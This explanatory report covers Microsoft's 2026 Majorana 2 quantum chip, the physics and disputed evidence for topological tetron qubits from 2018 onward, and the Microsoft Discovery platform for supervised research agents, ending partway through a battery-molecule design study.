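# Microsoft's Discovery AI agents, the Majorana 2 quantum chip and the 2029 target

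## The June 2026 announcement and the physics behind it

Microsoft presented Majorana 2, a quantum computing chip, on 2 June 2026 at Build, its annual conference for software developers. The chip succeeds Majorana 1, from 2025, and uses lead instead of aluminum. According to Microsoft's accompanying news feature, *Introducing Majorana 2*, the chip's qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, last 20 seconds on average, and some last as long as a minute. Microsoft described this as a thousandfold gain in reliability over the previous generation. SiliconANGLE's *With new Majorana 2 quantum chip, Microsoft claims dramatic breakthrough* (2026) led with that figure.

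Microsoft gave part of the credit to artificial intelligence. Its quantum team had been using Microsoft Discovery, the company's platform for running teams of AI agents on research and development. An AI agent is a language-model system that plans and carries out steps with software tools, under a scientist's supervision. The company opened Discovery to all customers the same day. It also said it now expects to have what it calls a scalable quantum computer by 2029, in half the time it had planned. Such a computer would be an error-corrected machine that engineers can enlarge until it is commercially valuable. Computer Weekly's *Agentic AI helps Microsoft speed-up viable quantum computer* (2026) opens by crediting an AI agent with helping to halve the wait.

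That line combines three claims that need separate evidence: that the device improved, that AI caused the improvement, and that the improvement halves the time to a useful machine. Microsoft Quantum's technical paper *20 Second Parity Lifetime in an InAs-Pb Tetron Device* (2026) attributes the longer lifetime to lead and does not mention AI in the main text. Microsoft's own accounts differ on the part AI played. Chetan Nayak, the company's head of quantum hardware, called the progress "enabled by AI" in his blog post *Majorana 2*, and Microsoft's product page, *Introducing Majorana 2*, describes the new materials as "designed with Agentic AI". According to the news feature, research on those materials began long before such agents existed, and the team used agents to help manage the manufacturing. The 2029 date is a forecast. All three claims also depend on what the device is, which is disputed.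 In Scientific American's *Microsoft's new quantum computer chip has a fundamental problem*, outside physicists objected that the data come from a single device and denied that the underlying technology works at all.

### Qubits and their errors

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit can be in a combination of the two, which physicists write as $a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle$. Reading it gives 0 with probability $|a|^2$ and 1 with probability $|b|^2$, and leaves the qubit in the state that was read. These probabilities don't fully describe the original state. The states $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(|0\rangle-|1\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$ both give 0 half the time and 1 half the time, yet they are as different from each other as 0 is from 1. They differ in the sign between the two parts, which is an example of what physicists call phase. Quantum algorithms work by arranging the phases so that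 the paths to wrong answers cancel and the paths to right ones add up.

A qubit can therefore go wrong in two ways. A flip turns 0 into 1 or the reverse, and a phase error changes the sign. Microsoft's approach descends from a theoretical paper, *Unpaired Majorana fermions in quantum wires*, in which Kitaev (2000) remarked that it is generally easy to get rid of one kind of error but not both. Almost anything that interacts with a qubit can cause either kind, and errors add up over long calculations. At one error per thousand operations, a calculation of a million operations will have about a thousand errors.

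The general remedy is error correction, which builds one reliable "logical" qubit from many unreliable physical ones. In the simplest scheme, three physical qubits represent one logical qubit, with 000 for 0 and 111 for 1. A machine measures whether the first two qubits agree and whether the last two agree. If one qubit has flipped, the two results identify which one. They don't reveal whether the stored value is 0 or 1, so the measurements preserve a combination of 0 and 1. This scheme detects flips but not phase errors, so practical codes add a second set of comparisons to detect changes in sign.

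Error correction works only if the physical error rate is below a threshold; above it, the extra qubits introduce more errors than the comparisons remove. Even below the threshold, each logical qubit can require many physical ones. Microsoft Quantum's *Roadmap to fault tolerant quantum computation using topological qubit arrays* (2025) describes a demonstration device that uses a 13 by 13 grid of 169 physical qubits for each logical qubit. The group expected commercially relevant problems to need hundreds if not thousands of logical qubits. Better physical qubits reduce the number needed for each logical qubit, and the group favors a physical error rate of about one in ten thousand. Topological qubits are appealing because they are meant to resist errors by spreading information over separated points of a material, so that a disturbance at any single point cannot corrupt it.

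### Electron pairs, parity and Majorana zero modes

In a superconductor, electrons bind into pairs that carry current without resistance. Breaking a pair produces two unpaired electrons, which physicists call quasiparticles. Each requires an energy of at least $\Delta$, the superconducting gap, so breaking a pair takes at least $2\Delta$. Microsoft Quantum gives the gap as about 1,300 microelectronvolts (µeV, millionths of an electronvolt) in its lead films and about 300 µeV in aluminum.

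Because electrons pair up, it matters whether their number is even or odd, a property called parity. An odd number leaves one electron without a partner, which raises the energy of a small superconducting island by about $\Delta$, as the review *Novel qubits in hybrid semiconductor-superconductor nanostructures* (Pita-Vidal, Seoane Souto and colleagues, 2025) explains. Parity looks like a promising place to keep information because it changes only when a single electron enters or leaves, so the information is protected from flips. Phase errors can still occur, because two states of different energy drift in phase relative to each other, and any noise in the energy difference makes the drift unpredictable.

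Kitaev's proposal was to make the odd electron cost nothing. His model is a row of $L$ sites, each of which holds one electron or none. On paper, one can split each site into two halves, much as a complex number splits into a real and an imaginary part. If $a$ is the operator that removes an electron from the first site, then

$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}(c_1 + i c_2),$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are called Majorana operators. In the ordinary phase of the material, the two halves of each site couple to each other and nothing is left over. In the topological phase, the second half of each site couples to the first half of the next site along. Every half then has a partner except $c_1$ at the left end of the row and $c_{2L}$ at the right end.

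Those two leftovers are the Majorana zero modes. Together they form a single electron state with zero energy, half of it at each end of the wire. Filling that state changes the parity but not the energy, so the phase no longer drifts. To cause a phase error, a disturbance would have to act on the product $i c_1 c_{2L}$, and therefore on both ends of the wire at once, which ordinary local noise does not do.

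The protection depends on how well the two modes are separated. In a wire of finite length they overlap slightly, which restores a small energy difference between even and odd. This difference is proportional to $e^{-L/\xi}$, where $L$ is now the length of the wire and $\xi$ is the coherence length, a distance that depends on the material. The factor falls from 0.37 when $L/\xi$ is 1 to about 0.00005 when it is 10. The wire must also be cold enough that its thermal energy is small compared with the topological gap, the smaller energy that separates the Majorana zero modes from other states in the wire. Thermal disturbances fall exponentially with the ratio of the gap to the thermal energy. At 50 millikelvin, a temperature Microsoft measured in an earlier device, the thermal energy is about 4.3 µeV. A topological gap of 30 µeV, typical of the better readings in the aluminum devices, suppresses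 thermal disturbances by a factor of roughly a thousand. The 70 µeV gap that Microsoft Quantum reports for lead suppresses them by a factor of roughly ten million.

Neither condition keeps out electrons from elsewhere. When a stray unpaired electron enters the zero-energy state, the parity flips, an event called quasiparticle poisoning. Bhattacharyya and van Heck (2026) distinguish the possible sources in *Dynamics of Majorana tetron qubits under quasiparticle poisoning*. Heat can create quasiparticles in the superconductor, but at these temperatures it creates almost none in either aluminum or lead. Electrons can also tunnel in from attached wiring. Finally, the superconductor can hold more quasiparticles than its temperature accounts for, for instance because stray radiation has leaked through the shielding and broken electron pairs. A larger superconducting gap helps with this last source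 because radiation then needs more energy to break a pair. Microsoft Quantum gives this as the main reason for the gain from lead.

Kitaev called his model simple but rather unrealistic. The laboratory version is a thin strip of superconductor on top of a semiconductor, which is indium arsenide in Microsoft's case. A strong magnetic field runs along the strip, and voltages on nearby electrodes, called gates, set the density of electrons. Theory predicts a topological phase in such a device if the material is clean enough. In dirtier material, an ordinary state called an Andreev bound state can produce signals like those of Majorana zero modes. Bhattacharyya and van Heck write that it is strongly debated whether existing devices reach the topological phase, and Pita-Vidal and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated a topologically protected Majorana qubit.

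### The tetron and its two measurements

One wire with two Majorana zero modes can hold an even or odd number of electrons, but it is not a usable qubit by itself, because switching between those states means adding or removing an electron. Microsoft's qubit, the tetron, therefore has two wires. They lie side by side, each 3.5 micrometers long in the lead device, and an ordinary superconducting bridge joins them at the middle, forming an H on its side. In the intended state, each of the four wire ends has a Majorana zero mode, with $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ on the upper wire and $\gamma_3$ and $\gamma_4$ on the lower. If the total number of electrons stays even, either both wires hold an even number, which represents 0, or both hold an odd number, which represents 1.

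Two complementary measurements read the tetron. Z reads the parity of one wire and so tells 0 from 1. X reads a joint parity across both wires, from the two modes at their left ends, and so tells $|0\rangle+|1\rangle$ from $|0\rangle-|1\rangle$. In symbols,

$$Z = i\gamma_1\gamma_2, \qquad X = i\gamma_1\gamma_3.$$

Swapping the order of two different Majorana operators changes the sign of their product. Z and X share $\gamma_1$, so $XZ = -ZX$. A state with a definite Z parity therefore cannot have a definite X parity (Stanescu and Tewari, 2026, *Proposing one-sided tetrons as topological qubits for Majorana-based quantum computation*).

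The hardware for the two readings is similar. For each reading, a quantum dot (a small pool of electrons under a gate) connects to the two relevant wire ends and closes a loop. An electron can pass between the dot and the wire through either end, and the interference between the two routes depends on the parity and on the magnetic flux through the loop. The interference changes the dot's capacitance, which a microwave circuit detects. When the circuit is left running, its signal jumps between two levels, and the average time between jumps is the parity lifetime. The 20 seconds in Microsoft's announcement is the parity lifetime for Z.

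A good qubit needs a long Z lifetime, but an ordinary bit has one too. Suppose a physicist prepares a tetron with the definite X value +1, the state $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$, and a colleague sets an ordinary bit to 0 or 1 by tossing a coin. In both cases, a Z reading gives 0 or 1 with equal chance, and every later Z reading repeats the first for as long as the Z value lasts. The physicist therefore can't distinguish the qubit from the bit using Z readings alone, even over a year. An X reading on the fresh tetron does reveal the difference, because it gives +1 every time, while a tetron set randomly to 0 or 1 would give +1 only half the time. If noise scrambles the phase before the X reading, the tetron behaves like the randomly set bit, however stable its Z value is.

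The *Roadmap* contains a test built on this point. Its model is the Stern–Gerlach experiment, in which a magnet splits a beam of particles in two. A second magnet at the same angle splits neither half any further, and one at a different angle splits each of them again. For a tetron the equivalent is to take X and Z readings in quick succession and compare neighbors:

| Two readings in a row | Working qubit | Ordinary bit, with "Z" and "X" reading the same thing | Qubit that loses its X value between readings |
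|---|---|---|---|
| Z, then Z | same answer | same answer | same answer |
| X, then X | same answer | same answer | random |
| Z, then X | random | same answer | random |

Repeated Z readings come out alike in all three columns. Only the combination of the other two rows singles out the working qubit.

By the summer of 2025, Microsoft had measured X and Z separately on an aluminum tetron. Microsoft Quantum's *Distinct Lifetimes for X and Z Loop Measurements in a Majorana Tetron Device* (2025) reports a Z lifetime of 12.4 milliseconds and an X lifetime of 14.5 microseconds, almost a thousand times shorter, and names rapid alternation between X and Z measurements as the group's next step. The paper on the lead device gives only a Z lifetime and leaves X to future work. Stanescu and Tewari cite an unpublished X figure of about 180 microseconds. They think the X lifetime is shorter probably because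 the Majorana modes within each wire overlap, which disturbs X but not Z.

The shorter lifetime limits the machine. The *Roadmap* estimates the chance of an error during a measurement as roughly $1 - e^{-\tau/T}$, where $\tau$ is the duration of the measurement and $T$ is the lifetime. For a one-microsecond measurement, a lifetime of 20 seconds gives one error in 20 million, and a lifetime of 180 microseconds gives one in 180. The target of one in 10,000 requires a lifetime of 10 milliseconds. By this estimate, the Z lifetime is 2,000 times longer than needed, and the X lifetime is more than 50 times too short.

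Even that may overstate the qubit's performance. *Measurement-induced enhancement of the X-parity lifetime in a Majorana tetron* (Laubscher, Sau and Das Sarma, 2026) calculates how measurement affects X. Connecting the quantum dot opens an energy difference between the two X states, and slow electrical noise, the most common kind, rarely causes jumps across such a difference. When the qubit is idle, the dot is disconnected and this protection is lost. At noise levels the paper considers representative, the X lifetime was microseconds under measurement, while the same qubit kept its phase for only tens of nanoseconds when left alone. This is a model and not an experiment on Microsoft's chip, but it gives a reason not to treat a lifetime recorded under continuous measurement as the qubit's storage time.

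### Computing by measurement

Microsoft's design calculates through measurements, whereas most quantum computers rotate the qubits with carefully shaped pulses and measure them at the end. Switching a dot on or off takes a simple pulse whose exact shape hardly matters, and a suitable sequence of parity readings has the same effect as a rotation. One standard operation, a quarter turn about the Z axis, takes a helper tetron and four readings: X on the helper, a joint Z parity of the helper and the working qubit, Y on the helper (a third parity, which pairs $\gamma_1$ with $\gamma_4$), and X on the helper again. The individual outcomes are random, but the control software records them and corrects for them later. The joint reading is a basic operation of the hardware and also the one that error-correcting codes use most.

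Parity readings generate only Clifford operations, a restricted set that a conventional computer can simulate efficiently. A general-purpose quantum computer needs at least one operation from outside the set, usually the T gate, which is an eighth of a turn about the Z axis. The topology of the wires does not protect this gate. The solution is to prepare many noisy copies of a special state, use the protected operations to distill them into a few clean ones, and use up one clean copy for each T gate. Nayak's post refers to this step as "magic state" preparation. The *Roadmap* allows an error rate of about one in a hundred in the raw copies, a hundred times its target for the parity readings.

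## Microsoft's topological qubits before Majorana 2, 2018 to 2025

Every operation in this design assumes that the wires are in the topological phase, which no instrument can measure directly. For most of the 2010s, physicists looked for this phase through one electrical signature, but other effects turned out to produce the same signature easily. Much of Microsoft's work before Majorana 2 went into finding better evidence.

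### The retracted 2018 paper

To look for the signature, an experimenter connects a metal contact to one end of the wire through a thin barrier. At voltages below the superconducting gap, a single electron from the contact has no state to enter, so hardly any current flows. If there is a state at zero energy, current gets through, and the conductance (the change in current per change in voltage) has a peak at zero voltage, called a zero-bias peak. For a Majorana zero mode at low temperature, the predicted height of the peak is exactly $2e^2/h$, where $e$ is the electron's charge and $h$ is Planck's constant. This height should stay the same when the experimenter makes the barrier stronger or weaker, producing a flat plateau in the data.

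A Microsoft-funded group at Delft University of Technology reported such a plateau in *Quantized Majorana conductance* (2017), which *Nature* published in 2018. The group used indium antimonide wires with a thin aluminum shell. It showed the plateau in one device and repeated it in another. For contrast, it also included a zero-bias peak from an ordinary Andreev bound state.

The authors retracted the paper in 2021. Leo Kouwenhoven, who led the group, later described the errors in *Perspective on Majorana bound-states in hybrid superconductor-semiconductor nanowires* (2024). One was a calibration mistake of almost 10% in the conductance. With the correct calibration, some of the data lay above $2e^2/h$, so the claim of an exact value no longer held. The experts who investigated the paper believed that confirmation bias had led its authors to concentrate on measurements that showed the expected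 value and ignore the plentiful evidence against it in the full data set. The group had already selected heavily among its devices, since by Kouwenhoven's account fewer than 5% had the good electrical properties it wanted. The rewritten version, *Large zero-bias peaks in InSb-Al hybrid semiconductor-superconductor nanowire devices* (2021), reported peaks of roughly the predicted height and no longer attributed them to Majorana zero modes.

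### The topological gap protocol

Better calibration would not have made the method reliable, because theorists had already shown that Andreev bound states can produce peaks of exactly the right height, and that these peaks can survive some changes in the settings. Pikulin, van Heck and colleagues (2021) cited the retraction as an example of the problem in *Protocol to identify a topological superconducting phase in a three-terminal device*. They proposed a method, developed largely at Microsoft, that looks for the transition into the topological phase as well as for the peaks.

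In an idealized wire, the transition happens when

$$V_x = \sqrt{\mu^2 + \Delta_{\rm ind}^2}.$$

Here $V_x$ is the energy the magnetic field gives an electron's spin, $\mu$ is the chemical potential, which a gate voltage controls, and $\Delta_{\rm ind}$ is the gap that the superconductor induces in the semiconductor beneath it. As the field rises from zero, the wire's energy gap shrinks, closes at this value and reopens above it, where the Majorana zero modes exist. The wire can't change phase without closing its gap. The closing involves the whole wire, whereas an Andreev bound state can sit at one end.

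Detecting it requires a device with a metal contact at each end and a grounded superconductor between them. The local conductance, which measures how the current at one end responds to a voltage at that same end, reveals zero-bias peaks. The non-local conductance measures how the current at one end responds to a voltage at the other. An electron contributes to it only if a state at that electron's energy extends through the wire. The lowest energy at which such a state exists is the transport gap.

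The protocol combines these measurements in a fixed order:

1. The team sweeps the magnetic field and the gate voltage for several settings of the end barriers, and reads the local conductance at both ends. Conventional readings take 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per point, so a fine scan could last weeks. Pikulin and colleagues proposed a much faster radio-frequency method.
2. Software marks the zero-bias peaks and groups them into clusters. It keeps the clusters in which both ends have a peak and the peaks survive changes to the barriers.
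3. Around each cluster, the team measures the local and non-local conductances over a range of voltages. In Microsoft's experiments this takes about a day.
4. Software estimates the transport gap at each point. It takes the largest voltage at which the non-local conductance stays below 5% of its maximum.
5. The device passes if the data contain a region with stable peaks at both ends and an open gap inside, and if the gap closes along the region's boundary. The gap inside must also be larger than the resolution of the measurement.

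Disorder tends to create peaks at only one end, which step 2 discards. Wires with peaks at both ends but a gap that closes and never reopens fail at step 5. A smooth change in electric potential near the ends of the wire is harder to screen out because it can create quasi-Majorana modes, which closely imitate Majorana modes. In one such simulation by Pikulin and colleagues, the gap closed along only 30% of the candidate region's boundary, compared with 93% in a moderately disordered wire. The protocol would probably reject the 30% region even though the same wire had a real topological phase. The designers accepted such misses to reduce false positives.

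In *InAs-Al Hybrid Devices Passing the Topological Gap Protocol* (2022), Microsoft Quantum reported that four devices, A to D, had passed the protocol, with maximum topological gaps between 20 and 60 µeV. Two similar devices, E and F, failed. The group had also run the protocol on hundreds of simulated wires, for which it could calculate whether the phase was topological, and found no false positives. Allowing for the limited number of simulations, it estimated with 95% confidence that the chance of a passing region not being topological was below 8%.

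The 8% figure applies to real devices only if the simulated wires resemble them, as the group itself stated. It is an upper bound on the false discovery rate, the share of passes that are wrong, which depends on how common the topological phase is among the candidates. Suppose, for illustration, that the protocol passes half of all topological candidates and one in a hundred ordinary ones. If 40 of every 100 candidates are topological, 20 pass correctly and 0.6 pass wrongly, so about 3% of the passes are wrong. If only 2 of every 100 are topological, one passes correctly and about one passes wrongly, so about half of the passes are wrong. If real wires are too disordered ever to reach the phase, every pass is wrong, however well the protocol did in simulation.

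### The dispute over the protocol

Physicists at the University of Basel had found that the gap can appear to close and reopen even in a wire that never becomes topological. Legg, Hess and colleagues (2023) reported in *Reply to Antipov et al., Microsoft Quantum* that this mechanism, together with ordinary zero-bias peaks at the wire's ends, satisfies the protocol. Microsoft researchers had presented a simulation in which it did not. The Basel group replied that this was a single example and that Microsoft had not supplied the simulation's parameters or data on request.

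Henry Legg, by then at the University of St Andrews, objected in *Comment on "InAs-Al hybrid devices passing the topological gap protocol"* (2025) that the protocol's outcome depends on how much data the analysis includes. Device B, one of the four that passed, fails when the analysis covers a narrower range of magnetic field. Legg also found that Microsoft had analyzed its simulations with different settings from its experiments, and argued that a loose definition of "topological" had made it easier to report zero false positives.

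Microsoft Quantum replied point by point in April 2025, in *Response to recent comments on Phys. Rev. B 107, 245423 (2023)*. It acknowledged that the experiment and simulations used different settings for whether the software averages over the end barriers. When the experimental setting was also applied to the simulations, one false positive appeared among about 700 regions. The group defended its definition as strict, saying that only about 10% of the simulated range of settings met it and that Legg's figure of 37% described only the part that had survived the protocol's first stage. It also argued that a wider field range gives a better estimate of the gap, and that a test can be sensitive to its settings without often mistaking an ordinary region for a topological one.

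The reply largely answers the objection about settings, because one error in 700 hardly matters. Device B is harder to settle, because an error rate averaged over simulated wires doesn't show which of two conflicting results for a particular wire is correct. Microsoft can still regard the failure on the narrower range as a miss, which the protocol tolerates by design. The group had also changed its emphasis. In 2022 it wrote that the protocol "determines whether topological superconductivity is present". In 2025 it called the protocol a tool for tuning a device into a topological regime, though it still maintained that a pass identifies the phase with high confidence. A tuning tool can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, as long as later measurements can tell the two kinds of state apart and so catch the mistakes.

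### Reading the parity of one wire

Conductance measurements connect the wire to outside contacts, so electrons enter and leave and the parity doesn't stay fixed. To read a qubit, Microsoft had to disconnect the wire from those contacts and detect the parity another way. The group described its method in *Interferometric Single-Shot Parity Measurement in InAs-Al Hybrid Devices* (2024), which *Nature* published in February 2025.

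The experiment used one wire segment about 3 micrometers long and three quantum dots, which completed a loop with it. The middle dot, 2.4 micrometers long, held about a thousand electrons. A smaller dot on each side linked it to one end of the wire and let the group adjust the strength of the link. If $t_L$ and $t_R$ are the strengths of the left and right routes between the middle dot and the wire, the combined coupling $t_C$ follows from

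$$|t_C|^2 = |t_L|^2 + |t_R|^2 + 2Z\,|t_L||t_R|\sin\phi.$$

In this formula $Z$ is $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the combined parity of the dots and the wire, and the magnetic flux through the loop sets the phase $\phi$. Suppose both routes have strength $t$. At $\sin\phi = 1$, the right-hand side is $4t^2$ for one parity and zero for the other, which is the largest possible contrast. At $\sin\phi = 0$, it is $2t^2$ for both parities, so a measurement cannot distinguish them. The routes must also have similar strengths, because the parity term vanishes if either one is cut.

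The coupling affects the dot's quantum capacitance, which describes how much charge shifts on or off the dot when its gate voltage changes slightly. A microwave circuit measured this nearly 15,000 times in a row over 67 milliseconds, taking 4.5 microseconds each time. At some values of the flux, the capacitance jumped back and forth between two levels up to 1 femtofarad apart, and at others the two levels merged. The separation returned each time the group changed the perpendicular magnetic field by 1.7 millitesla, as predicted for a loop of that area.

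The group interpreted each jump as a change of parity. The time between jumps averaged 2.0 milliseconds, and the group estimated that a single reading lasting the best duration would give the wrong parity 1% of the time. It repeated the measurement on the same device and then on another.

Three checks tied the signal to electrons in the wire. When the group injected quasiparticles into the superconductor, the time between jumps fell by half while their size barely changed, as would happen if stray electrons were flipping the parity. The jumps disappeared when the group disconnected the dots from the wire, which makes a defect elsewhere in the device a less likely cause. The flux pattern also disappeared at a lower magnetic field, where the wire should be an ordinary superconductor with an open gap. The rate of jumps implied a density of about one stray quasiparticle per cubic micrometer,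 compared with 0.6 in a separate device with similar shielding.

This is good evidence that the circuit read the parity of a low-energy state connected to both ends of the wire. It doesn't establish that the state was a pair of Majorana zero modes. The group wrote that the measurement alone cannot distinguish them from finely tuned Andreev bound states, although its modeling narrowed the properties such states could have. The oscillations were also delicate. Changing one gate voltage by 0.39 millivolts altered them, and changing it by 0.80 millivolts eliminated them. In the model, this happens because the energy difference between the two parities grows from zero to 3 and then 6 µeV, and the two routes become unbalanced. In a well-protected wire, that difference should stay close to zero except near the edges of the topological phase. The group attributed the variation to wires that were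 not much longer than the coherence length.

Legg (2025) doubted even the parity reading. *Comment on "Interferometric single-shot parity measurement in InAs–Al hybrid devices"* pointed out that the reading makes sense only if the wire has a superconducting gap, and that the protocol could classify the very regions Microsoft had used as either gapped or gapless. Legg interpreted the conductance data as showing highly disordered wires with no clear gap. Microsoft Quantum replied that its data did show a gap and that a gapless wire would not have produced the capacitance signal. The capacitance argument is more useful because it doesn't rely on the protocol. But ordinary superconducting states can also have a stable parity, so a successful parity reading doesn't establish which phase the wire is in. *Nature* published a formal critique of the parity paper in June 2026.

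### Majorana 1

Microsoft described the result in much stronger terms. On the day the *Nature* paper appeared, it announced Majorana 1 as the first quantum processor to run on topological qubits. It said it could now create and control Majorana zero modes "on demand", that topology protected the information in its qubits, and that it had already placed eight qubits on a chip designed to hold a million. It treated its selection for the final phase of a program run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, as validation of its plans.

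*Nature*'s editors had stated in the paper's published peer-review file that the results were not evidence of Majorana zero modes in the devices. They said they were publishing the work for a device design that might allow future experiments on such modes.

The announcement also went beyond the paper, which covers one kind of parity reading on one wire, corresponding to a Z measurement. A tetron also needs an X measurement, and for that Microsoft relied on data it had shared at a meeting of Station Q, its quantum research group. Microsoft listed entangling two qubits and detecting errors with all eight as future steps. So in February 2025, readers of the published record could check a parity measurement but not a working qubit, topological or otherwise.

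### Two lifetimes on one tetron

Microsoft Quantum released its X data in July 2025 in *Distinct Lifetimes for X and Z Loop Measurements in a Majorana Tetron*. It first ran the topological gap protocol on both wires of an aluminum tetron and chose a magnetic field of 2.3 tesla, at which both wires passed. After closing off the outside contacts, it connected one loop to measure X, then rearranged the gates to form the Z loop. In both configurations, the capacitance jumped between two levels with the expected dependence on flux.

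The Z jumps were slow enough for the group to time them individually and average the intervals. The X jumps came so quickly that the group used a statistical method. It compared the signal at each moment with the signal a time $t$ later and averaged over the whole record. Random measurement noise at one moment is unrelated to noise at the next, so it drops out for any $t$ above zero. Jumps between two levels leave a correlation that fades as

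$$\left(\frac{\Delta C}{2}\right)^2 e^{-2t/\tau_X},$$

where $\Delta C$ is the distance between the levels and $\tau_X$ is the lifetime, which the group found by fitting this curve to the data.

| | X measurement | Z measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the tetron in the loop | left halves of both wires, and the bridge | the whole lower wire |
| Lifetime | 14.5 microseconds | 12.4 milliseconds |
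| Duration of one reading | 2 microseconds | 50 microseconds |
| Chance that two readings in a row disagree | 16% | 0.5% |
| Main cause of flips, according to Microsoft | overlap of Majorana modes within each wire | stray quasiparticles |

The lifetimes explain most of the errors. The probability of a flip is about 13% during a 2-microsecond X reading and about 0.4% during a 50-microsecond Z reading. Faster X readings would not have solved the problem, because noise rises as the averaging time falls, and 2 microseconds was already the best compromise. The X lifetime was also measured at a favorable setting, and away from that setting it was only 2 to 5 microseconds.

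According to Microsoft, overlap within a wire disturbs only X, but a stray quasiparticle can flip either parity. The X data also contained slower jumps, roughly every 10 milliseconds, which the group attributed to the same quasiparticles that limited Z.

Heat could also have caused the fast X flips, by exciting electrons across the topological gap. The group thought this less likely because the X signal changed sharply when the group adjusted the voltages on the gates over the wires. Overlap should be very sensitive to those voltages and the topological gap much less so. The signal was clearest over a range of only tens of microvolts, and the best setting drifted by about 100 microvolts within five days. The group estimated an overlap energy of 0.1 to 0.3 µeV from the lifetimes away from the best setting.

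All of this reasoning assumes that Majorana zero modes are present. The group built its model around them partly because the wires had passed the topological gap protocol, so the objections to the protocol also apply to the explanation of the lifetimes. The group acknowledged that no measurement of this type can rule out non-topological states, since a model with additional "hidden" modes can give similar results if its parameters are finely tuned. It hoped that better and more complex devices would make such fine-tuning less plausible. The experiment also did not include the rapid alternation between X and Z measurements that would distinguish a working qubit from an ordinary bit.

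### What the next chip had to fix

If Microsoft's model is correct, the Z lifetime would increase if fewer quasiparticles reached the wires. It was already about six times that of the wire in the *Nature* paper with the same superconductor, possibly because of better shielding and filtering or the different shape of the aluminum. Using a superconductor with a larger gap was another option.

The X lifetime depended on the overlap, and therefore on $L/\xi$, the ratio of the wire's length to the coherence length. In the group's model, the rate of X flips is proportional to the square of the overlap energy, so it falls roughly as $e^{-2L/\xi}$. Raising $L/\xi$ by one should then lengthen the lifetime about sevenfold, other things being equal. The group put the ratio in its devices at slightly more than 1 and said fault-tolerant computing requires about 10. The overlap also affects a qubit between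 readings. Stanescu and Tewari note that when a tetron is disconnected from its dots, its X state rotates rapidly, so a known X value soon becomes a different state even without a random flip.

Longer wires would help, but they would make the Z measurement harder. Its quantum dot has to span the wire, and in a longer dot the energy levels lie closer together and adding an electron takes less energy, both of which weaken the signal. The alternative is to shorten $\xi$. In a clean wire, the coherence length is inversely proportional to the topological gap, so doubling the gap would halve $\xi$ and double the ratio. Stanescu and Tewari also list lower disorder and materials with stronger spin-orbit coupling, the interaction between an electron's spin and its motion.

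Microsoft's roadmap requires a lifetime of 10 milliseconds for one-microsecond readings. The aluminum tetron's Z lifetime was longer than that, but its X lifetime was about 700 times too short. With the device's actual 50-microsecond readings, even the Z lifetime would have needed to be half a second.

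## Microsoft Discovery from its 2025 launch to general release

Microsoft announced Microsoft Discovery at its Build conference on 19 May 2025 and gave selected organizations early access. The company was developing the software while its physicists measured the aluminum devices, and later credited the software with helping them build the next chip. The platform is meant for industrial research, from drugs to chip design, and its best-documented result comes from chemistry.

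### The coolant search

Microsoft's example at the launch was a liquid coolant in which data center operators immerse whole servers. Some existing coolants contain PFAS, long-lasting chemicals that many governments want to ban. According to Microsoft's *Transforming R&D with agentic AI* (2025), the company's researchers found a PFAS-free candidate in about 200 hours and then synthesized it in under four months. They tested some of its main properties, which matched the predictions.

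The announcement doesn't include the substance's name, the number of candidates screened or any measured values, so outsiders cannot check the match. Microsoft estimated that the search would otherwise have taken months, if not years. The announcement credits AI models and simulation tools and doesn't describe agents planning any of the work, so the coolant is weak evidence of what the agents can do.

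### How a task runs

Microsoft's documentation illustrates the platform with a drug search. A researcher asks for existing drugs that treat a certain disease, then for variants that bind more strongly to a protein, and finally for a way to make the best ones in a laboratory. The researcher enters these requests as one or more tasks. Each task has a description, a list of tasks that must finish first, and validation requirements, which are the criteria for a good result.

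The Discovery Engine, the software that coordinates the agents, then works through the tasks in a loop. It finds the tasks that are ready to start, assigns an agent to each, checks the finished work against the validation requirements and adds new tasks where it finds gaps. If a task fails several times, the engine refers it to the researcher. The loop can run for days, and Microsoft recommends that researchers check in every few hours to review results and leave notes, which the engine uses in its planning.

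Each agent has its own written instructions and access to particular tools and documents. One agent might search the literature while another runs a simulation. The agents look up information in the Bookshelf, a knowledge base that the customer builds from its own documents and published papers. The Bookshelf links related findings in a graph, which helps an agent find both single facts and themes that run through many papers. The tools are packaged scientific programs that run on what Microsoft calls the Discovery Supercomputer, a pool of processors in its Azure cloud.

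Earlier versions of the platform relied more on the researcher to lay out the steps. Microsoft has since deprecated these fixed workflows and recommends the engine for any job with several agents, because the engine can change the plan when a result is unexpected.

During the preview, the models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. New projects now use GPT-5.4 by default. Customers can add their own models, but the engine won't start without GPT-5.4 because it uses that model to validate tasks. The model compares the work with criteria that a person wrote. Microsoft warns that if the person wrote none, a task can pass without a meaningful quality check. A prediction can also meet every criterion and still be wrong, which only an experiment would reveal.

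The governance controls mostly cover access and record-keeping. Administrators decide who can use which resources, filters block harmful content, and the platform keeps every earlier version of an agent for audit. Microsoft's platform card, a document on the system's uses and limits, lists human review as a core protection against mistakes. It warns of "loop drift", in which small inaccuracies compound over repeated steps, and says the platform is poorly suited to work that people cannot review at key decision points. It also warns that long conversations can lose details and that an engine with too many agents available may choose badly among them.

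### A battery molecule, from question to laboratory

A post on Microsoft's *discovery engine* page describes a battery molecule as the platform's first end-to-end scientific result with laboratory validation. *Closed-Loop Molecular Design with Calibrated Deference* (Cheng, Broadbent and colleagues, 2026) describes the work in detail, including several of the system's mistakes. The researchers were from Microsoft, Yale University, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the company CanAm Bioresearch.

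The molecule is for a redox flow battery, which stores energy in tanks of liquid. Molecules in the negative liquid take up electrons when the battery charges and release them when it discharges. A molecule's reduction potential is the voltage at which it takes up electrons, and a more negative value gives the battery a higher voltage. The molecule must also dissolve well, last for many cycles and be practical to make.

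The chemists started from benzo[c]cinnoline, a rigid molecule of fused rings. Their baseline was a working version with two sulfonate groups that other researchers had already made. The team gave Discovery its goals in plain language, along with two machine-learning models that predict reduction potential and solubility, a program that scores how hard a molecule is to make, and another that plans its synthesis. Discovery then ran three rounds of design without supervision and produced 17 candidates.

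In the first round, Discovery tried four kinds of change in parallel. One attached a phosphonate group to make the molecule more soluble, with a linker to limit the group's effect on the reduction potential. The solubility model predicted a 26-fold improvement over the bare rings, and Discovery chose this compound for further work.

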